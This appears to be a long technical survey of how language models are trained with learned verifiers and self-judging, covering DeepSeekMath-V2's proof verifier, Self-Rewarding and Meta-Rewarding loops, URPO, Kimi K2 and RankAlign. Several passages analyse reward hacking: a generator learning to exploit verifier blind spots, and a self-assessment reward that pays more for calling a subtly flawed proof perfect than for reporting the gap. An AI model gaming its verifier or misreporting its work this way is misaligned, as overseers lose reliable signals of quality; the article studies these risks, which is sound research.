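| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A generator that fails to find a valid proof doesn't lose reward by saying so, because the verifier scores the proof either way. It also can't earn a high reward by writing bad proofs and reporting their flaws, since most of the reward depends on the proof. The best strategy is to find and fix faults before finishing. The prompt includes the scoring rules and the warning "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

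The warning overstates what the system can detect. The second term rewards agreement with the verifier, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right. Suppose the verifier misses a subtle gap and gives the proof a score of 1. The generator earns 1 if it calls the proof perfect but only 0.76 if it reports the gap and scores itself 0. The reward also doesn't encourage the generator to express doubt. If a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, calling it perfect earns an average of 0.144 from the second term, while calling it a failure earns at most 0.096.

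### Replacing the experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the verifier needed new labeled proofs to keep up. Expert labeling was slow. To speed it up, Shao and colleagues gave the experts several of the verifier's critiques of each proof, and found that checking a reported fault was easier than finding one. A meta-verifier can do that check, so they automated the whole process:

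1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports a fault several times. The critique stands if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets 1. Any other proof is discarded or goes to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labeling entirely. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks but give no figures. *ScalePRM* (2025), from the following month, also uses a model to critique verifications, in its case to label training data that has no known answers.

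A verifier can learn from its own labels because many critiques together find more faults than one does. If a single critique has a 10% chance of finding a certain fault, 16 independent critiques all miss it about 19% of the time, and 64 all miss it about 0.1% of the time. Training on the resulting labels can teach the verifier to find in one attempt what used to take dozens. But if the verifier has no chance of finding a fault, more critiques don't help. The proof gets a label of 1, the verifier learns to accept that kind of argument, and the generator earns full reward for writing it.

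In each round, Shao and colleagues train the verifier first, and the generator starts as a copy of it. They then fine-tune one model on accepted samples to combine both abilities, and this model becomes the next round's verifier. Models that are better at writing proofs do seem to be better at rejecting bad ones. Across 11 models and 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between the two abilities. The abilities are still distinct, since GPT-5.5 made few reasoning errors in its own proofs but overlooked many in other models' proofs.

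### Results by who graded them

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues used the final generator to both write and check proofs. The search starts with 64 proofs, each with 64 critiques. In every round, it takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight critiques, and writes a revised proof for each pair. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. The three contest results below depend on this search, which uses far more computation than a single attempt.

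The two percentages for IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems, are as listed in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026).

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
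| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | Experts | 99.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | Experts | 61.9% |
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, up to 8 successive attempts | Its own verifier | Scores rose with more attempts |

The best human score on the 2024 Putnam was 90. Google DeepMind's Deep Think system, which had reached the gold-medal standard at IMO 2025, scored 89.0% on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 65.7% on the advanced half.

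The expert grades are the best evidence that the generator didn't just learn to fool its verifier. In the contests, the experts graded the proofs that the verifier scored highest. If the generator had been exploiting the verifier's mistakes, convincing but wrong proofs would have been concentrated in this group, but most of the proofs were correct. However, there were only 24 contest problems, and they were already public when the model came out. Shao and colleagues also didn't train a version without the self-assessment reward or one without the automatic labels, so it isn't clear how much either contributed.

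The results graded by the verifier are weaker evidence. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy this verifier or earlier versions of it, while GPT-5 and Gemini were not, so the comparison on the in-house problems favours DeepSeekMath-V2. On the shortlist problems, a rising score could mean that the proofs are better or that they have faults the verifier is more likely to miss. Somewhat reassuringly, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* regraded the model's ProofBench proofs with a model judge and reported scores of 99.5% and 57.7%, close to the experts' grades, though the judge was another DeepSeek model.

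### How independent the verifier is

The human judgement in the system came from experts, who scored proofs and rated critiques. In the last two rounds, models alone produced the new labels. The verifier had learned to do the meta-verifier's job, so the same weights could perform both checks. The meta-verifier doesn't penalize a critique for missing errors, so the labeling process can't correct for a flaw that every critique misses. Repeating the checks removes much of the random error but not the systematic error.

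Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, show that labels can be unreliable even when they come from outside models. They kept a proof only if five judgements by models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google all agreed. People then checked samples from each of 30 batches, which differed in the source of the problems, the prompting method and the model that wrote the proofs. Twelve batches failed because the unanimous verdicts disagreed too often with the human ones. In the batches that passed, agreement averaged 94.3%. After training on the accepted data, a 32-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy on proofs labeled by people rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. DeepSeek's quality checks may have served the same purpose as these audits, but it's hard to know how strict they were without published figures.

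In the Nvidia study *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a verifier's results on proofs but did not make it more precise on problems with final answers. They concluded that current models often reward style or procedure instead of mathematical validity, though they did not test DeepSeek's verifier.

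In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a fault that no amount of repeated judging would have caught. They had three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra judge the same proofs eight times each. One proof received full marks in all 24 judgements, although it relied on an invalid symmetry argument and an explicit counterexample refuted its conclusion. A jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave it 0. Validators from other families can therefore catch errors that a model and other versions of it miss, but they don't always. When the Nemotron system entered IMO 2026, its own verifier and the outside jury both put its total at about 32 points, while the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, the two hardest to judge, which officially scored one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this small error,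 two points out of 42, to a blind spot that the model judges share.

### Learned proof verifiers in 2026

By February 2026, the system in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), built from off-the-shelf models, had beaten DeepSeekMath-V2 on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench under expert grading. Only Google DeepMind's Aletheia scored higher than that system.

Later projects still use DeepSeekMath-V2's methods in simplified form, though its scores have been surpassed. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) describe the original in *QED-Nano* as hard to reproduce, because DeepSeek did not release the training data or reward functions and because the method needed human judgements at several stages. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 proofs written by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it with GRPO. The reward came from GPT-OSS-20B, which shares no weights with the generator. It graded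 each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, written for that problem, that set out what a good solution should contain. QED-Nano scored 40% on IMO-ProofBench in single attempts and 57% with a much longer search.

The Nemotron system scored 30 points at IMO 2026, one more than a gold medal required. Moshkov and colleagues trained one of its three models by reinforcement learning with a reward that mostly followed DeepSeek's, but they gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. The model still improved, so the self-assessment reward is not essential for learning to write proofs. It could still help, because they did not compare training with and without it.

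They also measured how strict a verifier should be when its verdicts determine when to stop searching. The table gives results on 300 proofs, judged against the outside jury's verdicts.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted | Wrong proofs accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, 8 of 8 judgements | 77.2% | 31.6% | 0.46 |
| Two specialised models, 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 0.44 |
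| Two specialised models, 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 0.18 |

Moshkov and colleagues chose the last rule, which has by far the lowest J. A wrong proof that passes ends the search for that problem, but a correct proof that fails stays in the pool and can still be submitted. Rejecting most correct proofs is a bigger problem when the verifier sets training rewards, because it leaves the generator with few successes to learn from.

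General-purpose models still judge harder mathematics unevenly. Kong and colleagues tested 11 of them on 888 university-level proofs chosen for being hard to judge. GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and 26.7% of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and 62.1% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues then trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. When a proof had to pass all eight checks, this model accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs and 15.0% of the invalid ones in a 94-proof test. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% and 20.0% of the same proofs, so expert labels gave a much smaller model an advantage.

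*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., October 2026) compared 20 models with human graders on 48 olympiad solutions containing planted errors. Agreement between two human graders was 0.76, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and no model agreed with the humans as closely. The set is small, and people wrote the errors, so they may differ from those a generator makes during training.

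Proof assistants such as Lean avoid most of these problems. A person or model writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six problems at IMO 2025. A learned verifier adds the ability to read ordinary prose, give partial credit and explain what is wrong with a failed attempt. *LeanPRM* (2026) combines the two approaches by using Lean to supervise a verifier that checks natural-language proofs step by step.

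## Models that score their own answers: Self-Rewarding Language Models and its successors

Experts' scores and people's choices between answers are expensive to collect, and a reward model trained on them is usually frozen before the generator's training starts. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) proposed using one model to both generate answers and judge them. The model answers a prompt several times, scores its own answers, and trains on those scores. Because the same network does both, Yuan and colleagues hoped that training would improve its judging as well as its answers.

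### The original training loop

Yuan and colleagues began with a pretrained Llama 2 70B that had not been fine-tuned and two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations with human rankings. The first set had 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers, and the second had 1,630 examples of answers being judged. Open Assistant contains no written judgements, so the researchers fine-tuned a version of the model on the first set and used it to write them, each with a short justification and a score. They kept only the judgements whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

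With the scoring prompt, the model gives an answer up to five points, adding one for each criterion it meets. The first point is for being relevant, the second for covering a substantial part of the question, the third for answering its basic elements usefully, the fourth for being clear, direct and well organised, and the fifth for showing expert knowledge and fitting the user's question with nothing superfluous. Before any training on judging examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of answer pairs using this prompt, but on only 26.6% using another five-point prompt that described each score as a separate level of quality.

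After fine-tuning on the seed data, each round has the following steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat, writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times, and the average becomes the answer's score.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
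5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model starts the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 pairs of high-scoring and rejected answers, and the second produced 6,942. The rejected answers were important, since adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data did not help.

The win rates in the table come from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts.

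| Measure | Seed data only | After one self-judged round | After two self-judged rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers also became more than twice as long, and judges such as GPT-4 tend to favour long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They also did their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, and the later models again did better. This is some evidence that the answers improved, though the sample was small and people can favour long answers too.

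Most of the improvement in judging came from human data. Training on the judging examples raised agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, while the two self-judged rounds added only 3 points. Those rounds included no new judging examples, so Yuan and colleagues attribute the 3 points to the model getting better at following instructions in general.

The method hardly helped with maths and logic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this is because it mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew, and because Open Assistant has few reasoning problems. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to this weakness by having the model judge each step of a solution.

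The loop also had more outside help than the name "self-rewarding" suggests. Besides the human seed data and the prompts from Llama 2-Chat, it used Claude 2 to compare checkpoints saved every 200 steps and help decide when to stop training.

### Training the judge as well

In this loop, nothing directly trains the judge after the seed data. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third task for the same model, comparing its own judgements. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. It then takes the answer with the most varied scores, compares the judgements of that answer two at a time, and picks the more accurate one. It makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because models often favour whichever text comes first. The comparisons give each judgement an Elo rating, as in chess. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgements form a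 DPO pair, so the model is trained to judge as well as to answer.

To limit length, the method also picks the shortest of the answers with nearly the top score as the preferred answer, and the longest of those near the bottom as the dispreferred one. The baseline was the original loop with the same length control, to isolate the effect of training the judge. Both versions started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. The win rates below are from AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for length.

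| Self-judged rounds | Trained on answers only | Trained on answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The version trained on answers only had almost stopped improving by the fourth round, while the other version gained another 4 points. Average answer length stayed close to 2,000 characters in both, so this improvement is more convincing than the one in the original experiment.

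It is less clear that a better judge caused this. On 170 pairs of answers labeled by GPT-4, the shared starting model agreed with GPT-4 51.5% of the time. After four rounds, agreement was 57.4% with judge training and 53.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance in a test this small. In a second test, each model picked its own best and worst answers from a set of seven, and GPT-4 compared the two. The final models were practically tied, at 64.5% and 64.4%.

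Training on comparisons between judgements also made the model more biased. When two judgements gave different scores, it initially preferred the one with the higher score 63.0% of the time, which rose to 97.7% after one round. When the scores were equal, its preference for the judgement listed first rose from 47.8% to 87.8%. The average score it gave to a fixed model's answers climbed from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left little room to distinguish good answers from very good ones. The researchers trained the model's judging in the first two rounds only, and trained on answers alone in the last two.

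### When a model can learn from its own scores

Self-judging can help only if a model's outputs are better after it filters them by its own scores. Song and colleagues measure this improvement with the generation-verification gap. They divide the loop into verifying the outputs, filtering them, and retraining on those that remain, and they measure the gap before retraining because retraining can raise accuracy for other reasons. In their experiments, part of the first round's gain came from models learning to write answers in the required format.

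They measured the gap for pretrained models without chat training. In the results below, each Qwen-1.5 model solved GSM8K problems, reasoned in writing before scoring each of its solutions from 1 to 10, and kept those that scored at least 8. The relative gap is the share of the possible improvement, averaged over problems.

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
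| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | −0.01 points | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 0.95 points | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.14 points | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.84 points | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.69 points | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.84 points | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.47 points | 15.0% |

The absolute gap stays near 2 points for models with 4 billion or more parameters, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to detect. The relative gap grows with model size, apart from a dip at 7 billion. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap rises in proportion to the logarithm of pretraining compute, but only with some scoring methods.

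The contrast is sharper in Llama 2, where the same scoring method gave a relative gap of 0.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 1.8% for the 13-billion one and 12.2% for the 70-billion one. Yuan and colleagues used the largest model, so their results may not carry over to the smaller ones. The largest model could also distinguish its good maths solutions from its bad ones to some extent, which supports their view that the choice of prompts was partly responsible for the lack of progress in maths.

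The gap also depends on the task. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, no Qwen-2 model gained a full point from filtering, although the largest answered 41.5% correctly. A model that hasn't learned who wrote a song is no more likely to recognise the right name than to produce it.

The ease of checking a task in principle is a poor guide to whether a particular model can check it. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but on four-by-four puzzles the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained nothing from filtering its own answers, while the 72-billion-parameter model went from 8.8% to 25.8% correct. Song and colleagues suggest that models have seen many checks of maths solutions in pretraining but few of Sudoku grids, so only the largest can work out how to check them.

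Different ways of scoring also catch different mistakes, so a developer can get more from a self-judge by combining them, without any outside data. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, filtering by the probability of the label "Correct" gave a gap of 5.3 points, and filtering by a score from 1 to 10 gave a gap of 2.8 points. Keeping only solutions that passed both filters gave a gap of 7.7 points.

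But when Song and colleagues repeatedly retrained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own accepted solutions, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all sizes. The models' solutions also became less varied. A single attempt became more likely to succeed, but the chance of finding at least one correct solution among many attempts fell. That chance did not fall when the researchers used correct labels to filter the solutions, but it did when a 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions, because any judge that accepts some wrong answers can lead the generator to settle on them.

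*RLSR* (2025) is more optimistic, reporting that models learned complex reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning with their own verdicts as the reward and no outside verification. In the most complete version, the model also wrote the questions. The method relies on tasks where checking an answer is easier than finding one, which fits Song and colleagues' account. *RLSR* lists reward hacking and the choice of prompts as remaining problems.

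### Why the improvement levels off

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with two equations. Let S be the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers, and V its uncertainty about the answers it selects from several attempts. Uncertainty here is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to an answer, so lower values count as better. The gap is G = S − V. Sun and colleagues assume that this gap drives the changes in both quantities:

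rate of change of S = −α(kG − b)

rate of change of V = −β(kG − b)

where α, β, k and b are constants fitted to the data. Training improves the ordinary answers faster than the selected ones, so α is larger than β and the gap shrinks. If t is the number of passes over the training problems and G₀ is the starting gap, then

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × exp(−k(α − β)t)

The gap falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly towards b/k. The uncertainty of ordinary answers ends at

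final S = starting S − (α / (α − β)) × (G₀ − b/k)

Suppose b is zero and α is three times β. If S starts at 1.0 and V at 0.6, the gap is 0.4 and S falls to 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. If V starts at 0.8 instead, the gap is 0.2 and S falls only to 0.7. A model that starts with a larger gap therefore ends up better, and running more rounds can't make up for a small starting gap.

The equations were fitted to results and aren't derived from how neural networks learn. They explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty over ten rounds for Phi-4-mini on two sets of maths problems. Sun and colleagues also compared versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The fitted α was 146 for a version with only basic fine-tuning, but 16 for one that had already gone through extra maths training and reinforcement learning. Models that have already had such training may therefore have less to gain from judging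 themselves.

The main weakness is that capability is measured by uncertainty rather than correctness, so a model that became confidently wrong would count as more capable. The procedure also makes V lower than S almost by construction, because it discards answers the model scores low, then selects the most probable of the rest, allowing for length. Accuracy did rise in the experiments, from 30.3% to 45.1% for Phi-4-mini on the MATH problems and from 63.1% to 88.7% for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K. But these figures are for the problems the models trained on, so they don't show how much of the improvement would carry over to new ones.

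*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler loop in which confidence can grow without new information. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer, with no judging prompt. If one answer is twice as probable as another, an exact update makes it four times as probable, and the next makes it sixteen times as probable. This process, called sharpening, improves accuracy only where the model already favours correct answers. Guarantees for this loop don't automatically apply to a model that writes critiques, since a critique may reveal a fault in a high-probability answer.

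Outside data can add information that the loop lacks. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the selected answers with answers by DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. Compared with self-improvement alone, this raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on MATH by 3.4 points but lowered its score on GSM8K by 0.8 points, where the small model's selected answers were already about as good as DeepSeek-V3's. Adding the outside answers in the first round, in a later round or evenly across rounds made little difference, at most 2.2 points.

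### Keeping one model but adding outside checks

Some developers keep the single model but continue to train its judging on outside data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, argue that a self-judge needs human preferences throughout training, or the generator may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Their method uses GRPO on three kinds of task in the same batch:

- For maths and programming problems, the model writes solutions and a rule checker sets the reward.
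- For preference data, the model scores a set of ready-made answers, and its reward depends on how well its ranking matches the known one.
- For open-ended prompts, the model writes eight answers, sees them all together in a second prompt and scores each one. These scores are the rewards.

The reward for ranking is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a ranking with five right and one wrong gets a reward of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the first two kinds of task, so that it has some skill at judging before its scores count as rewards.

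Lu and colleagues compared this with GRPO guided by a separate reward model. They trained that model on the same preference data and had it write its scores in the same format. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the maths figures are averages over six tests.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate reward model | AlpacaEval, URPO | Maths, separate reward model | Maths, URPO |
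|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.24 | 44.84 | 32.66 | 35.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.77 | 39.25 | 39.75 | 39.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra reasoning training | 36.15 | 41.49 | 26.42 | 27.43 |

URPO had the higher AlpacaEval score each time, but Qwen2.5-7B improved only slightly from its score of 41.61 before any of this training. That model's average score on the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions was 16.46 with URPO and 12.08 with the separate reward model. Training collapsed on the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B, so the Llama result comes from a more capable starting model.

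We can learn little about self-judging from the maths gain, because a rule checker scored the maths answers under both methods. When Lu and colleagues removed the self-judged prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's maths average was still 35.03. The gain more likely came from learning to rank answers, which also helped models solve problems when Chen and colleagues trained them only to judge. The self-judged prompts mainly affected open-ended answers, and removing them lowered the AlpacaEval score to 31.43.

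The preference data was essential for judging. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model picks the better of two answers, the separate reward model scored 83.55. A version of URPO trained on preference and reasoning tasks, but not on self-judged prompts, scored 85.15. Without preference data, the score was 62.39, not far above the untrained model's 57.22. Lu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model can't become a reliable judge from its own scores alone. They give no RewardBench score for the version that reached 44.84 on AlpacaEval, so it's unclear whether training on its own scores made that model a better or worse judge. They also don't report how good the answers were when the judge was trained without preference data.

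*LaSeR* (2025) trains a model to score its own answers for correctness instead of preference. It computes the score from the probability that the model assigns to one chosen token immediately after its solution. During ordinary RLVR, a second loss penalises the squared difference between this score and the outside verifier's reward. The model learns to predict whether its solution is correct, so it can later rank its own solutions when no verifier is available. Scoring adds very little computation because the model doesn't have to write a critique.

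The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes Moonshot AI's use of a self-judge in a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The model first learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data, then compares its own answers in pairs using written criteria. Some criteria describe the general values the company wants, others are meant to prevent reward hacking, and staff write more for particular kinds of request. The paper gives writing a research report as an example of a task where this feedback is useful.

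Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks runs at the same time, and its results continuously update the critic. If the critic prefers a solution that fails its tests, the test result can correct that preference. Moonshot AI expects better judgement on checkable tasks to carry over to tasks such as creative writing. This is plausible for factual accuracy and reasoning, but less so for judging whether a poem is good. Moonshot AI credits the method with broad improvements but reports no result with the critic's updates turned off.

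### A self-judge or a separate reward model

The case for having a model judge its own answers rests partly on saving resources. Lu and colleagues' URPO needs only one model in memory and one training run. But written judgements take a lot of computation. A round of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used 5,000 prompts, seven answers per prompt and 11 judgements per answer, for a total of 385,000 judgements. A conventional reward model could score the same 35,000 answers with one pass each. URPO needs less computation because one written judgement covers all eight answers to a prompt. Self-judging also saves fewer human labels than it first appears to, since every system here that reports strong results on open-ended prompts began with human preference data or continued to use it.

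A self-judge can also improve along with the generator, whereas a fixed reward model has to score an ever stronger one, a problem that Lu and colleagues call "competence mismatch." The self-judge changes with every update, but it doesn't necessarily get better at judging. In the rerun of the original loop, agreement with GPT-4 fell from 56.5% to 53.0% between the first round and the fourth on the pairs that GPT-4 had labeled, while it rose from 55.2% to 64.4% on the pairs that the model picked itself. The meaning of a score can also drift, as when the average rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 on the same model's answers. A developer who sees the reward go up during training can't tell whether the answers are better or the judge is giving higher scores for the same quality.

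Direct comparisons so far slightly favour self-judging. Besides Lu and colleagues' results, there is the Meta-Rewarding experiment that replaced the 8-billion-parameter self-judge with a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model. After one round, the win rate was 24.6% with the separate model and 27.9% with the self-judge. The researchers suspect that the larger model favoured long answers, so the gap may reflect a poor choice of reward model. SPPO, which used a different reward model trained on many human and GPT-4 judgements, reached 38.8% from the same Llama model, close to Meta-Rewarding's 39.4%. GPT models were the final judges for all of these results.

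The remaining concern is that models may favour their own outputs. Song and colleagues found that every model they tested gave its own solutions 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, though many of the solutions were wrong. They call this self-bias. It shows that the models were lenient, but to tell whether they favoured their own work, one would have to compare these scores with the scores the same models gave equally good solutions by other models.

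Uniform leniency does little harm in training unless scores reach the top of the scale, where good answers tie with bad ones. If a model adds two points to the score of everything it writes, the extra points cancel when DPO compares two of its answers or GRPO subtracts the group's average. A bias towards particular features does not cancel. If a model gives higher scores to answers in its most familiar style, or to answers that repeat its own false beliefs, the bias determines which answers it learns from. A separate reward model can have such biases too, but it is less likely to have exactly the same ones as the generator.

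## Training a model to rank answers as it judges them: RankAlign and FLORA

The generator-validator gap is the disagreement between how likely a model is to write an answer and how it judges that answer when asked. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with examples from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model rates "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answers no when asked "Do you think olives are fruit?". The reverse can also happen. The model agrees that a poodle is a mammal, but rates "mammal" as a fairly unlikely way to finish "A poodle is a kind of".

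A model's answers and judgements come from the same weights, so training can reduce the disagreement between them by changing either one. This disagreement is different from the generation-verification gap, because a model can disagree with itself constantly and still gain nothing from selecting among its own answers if its judgements are worse than its answers. The names are easy to confuse, and *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of unsolved questions, uses "generator-validator gap" for a difference in accuracy between judging and answering.

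### Measuring the disagreement

In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often a model's verdict matched its answer. A model that approved every answer would score perfectly, so in some tasks they randomly asked for either a right or a wrong answer and checked whether the verdict fitted the request. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then fine-tuned Alpaca-30B only on exchanges in which the answer and verdict agreed, raising its consistency from 60% to 93%.

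Rodriguez and colleagues wanted the two sides to agree on unlikely and wrong answers too, since judges often have to score answers that other models wrote. They therefore compare scores over a whole set of candidate answers. For a candidate answer A,

generator's log-odds = log( P(A) / (1 − P(A)) )

judge's log-odds = log( P(Yes) / P(No) )

P(A) is the probability of the answer's first token after the question. P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities of the two verdicts when the prompt asks whether A is right, each summed over spellings such as "yes" and "Yes". If a model gives "fruit" a probability of 20%, the generator's log-odds are log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. If it gives "Yes" 30% and "No" 60%, the judge's log-odds are log(0.3/0.6), or −0.69. Agreement is measured by the correlation between the two numbers across all questions and candidates, so they don't have to be equal.

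For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was 0.76 on pairs of a thing and a category, such as poodle and mammal. Part of this is because both sides tend to favour correct answers. The correlation was 0.55 among correct answers alone and 0.45 among wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a trivia question set, it was only 0.19.

The older measure can improve while the correlation gets worse. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B to find synonyms that fit a sentence, using a version of Li and colleagues' method, the judge's approval of the model's own top answers rose from 41.5% to 93.4%, but the correlation over all candidates fell from 0.58 to 0.55.

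### RankAlign's two directions

RankAlign trains on two question-answer pairs at a time, which can come from different questions. In the default version, the generator decides which pair should rank higher. Call the pair with the more probable answer w and the other l. The loss is

loss = −log σ( β × (log P(Yes | w) − log P(Yes | l)) )

If the model is more likely to write "fruit" after the olive prompt than "mammal" after the poodle prompt, training makes the judge more likely to say "Yes" to the olive answer than to the poodle answer. Training uses only pairs in which one answer is at least 12 times as probable as the other. The loss resembles DPO's, but it compares the probability of the same word, "Yes", after two different prompts, and it doesn't use a frozen copy of the model to limit how far the model changes.

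The reverse version, RankAlign-V2G, lets the judge decide the order and trains the generator to follow it:

loss = −log σ( β × (log P(answer in w) − log P(answer in l)) )

Moving the judge towards the generator closed more of the gap in all ten combinations of model and task, and raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the generator's probabilities are better calibrated because they come more directly from pretraining, while the ability to judge depends more on later training. It may also be easier to change the probability of one word than the probabilities of many different answers.

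The table shows both directions for Gemma-2-2B on the category pairs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 50%. For the generator's accuracy, an answer counts as accepted if it is among the 100 most likely continuations.

| Training | Correlation | Judge's AUROC | Generator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
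| None | 0.76 | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Judge moved towards generator | 0.94 | 93.5% | 83.8% |
| Generator moved towards judge | 0.87 | 95.6% | 90.2% |

### What agreement is worth

The default version achieved the higher correlation, but it made the judge worse and did not improve the generator. The reverse version improved the generator by 6.5 points and harmed the judge less, so it is clearly the better choice here for a developer who wants better answers. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the choice of direction may depend on the use and on which side is more accurate. If the judge was more accurate, training it to follow the generator removes the information that could have corrected the generator's mistakes.

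The results on TriviaQA are worse. Every test answer was correct, so a good judge would have accepted them all. After the default training, the share the judge accepted fell from 63.7% to 39.8% for Gemma-2-2B, from 100% to 5% for Llama-3.2-3B, and from 64.3% to zero for the chat-trained version of that Llama model. In the last case, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.65 even though the judge came to reject every answer. The loss controls only the order of the judge's scores, so they can all fall below the point where "No" becomes more likely than "Yes". Training in the reverse direction lowered Gemma's generator accuracy on TriviaQA from 88.6% to 71.6%.

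In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training models to be more consistent, but warn that a model can satisfy a consistency measure in useless ways. They recommend combining such training with an ordinary objective or limiting how far the model can drift. RankAlign does neither by default. When Rodriguez and colleagues added a frozen copy of the model to the loss, they judged the overall effect neutral to negative. On TriviaQA, however, it kept Gemma's generator accuracy at 86.0%, compared with 44.5% without it, and the correlation was also higher.

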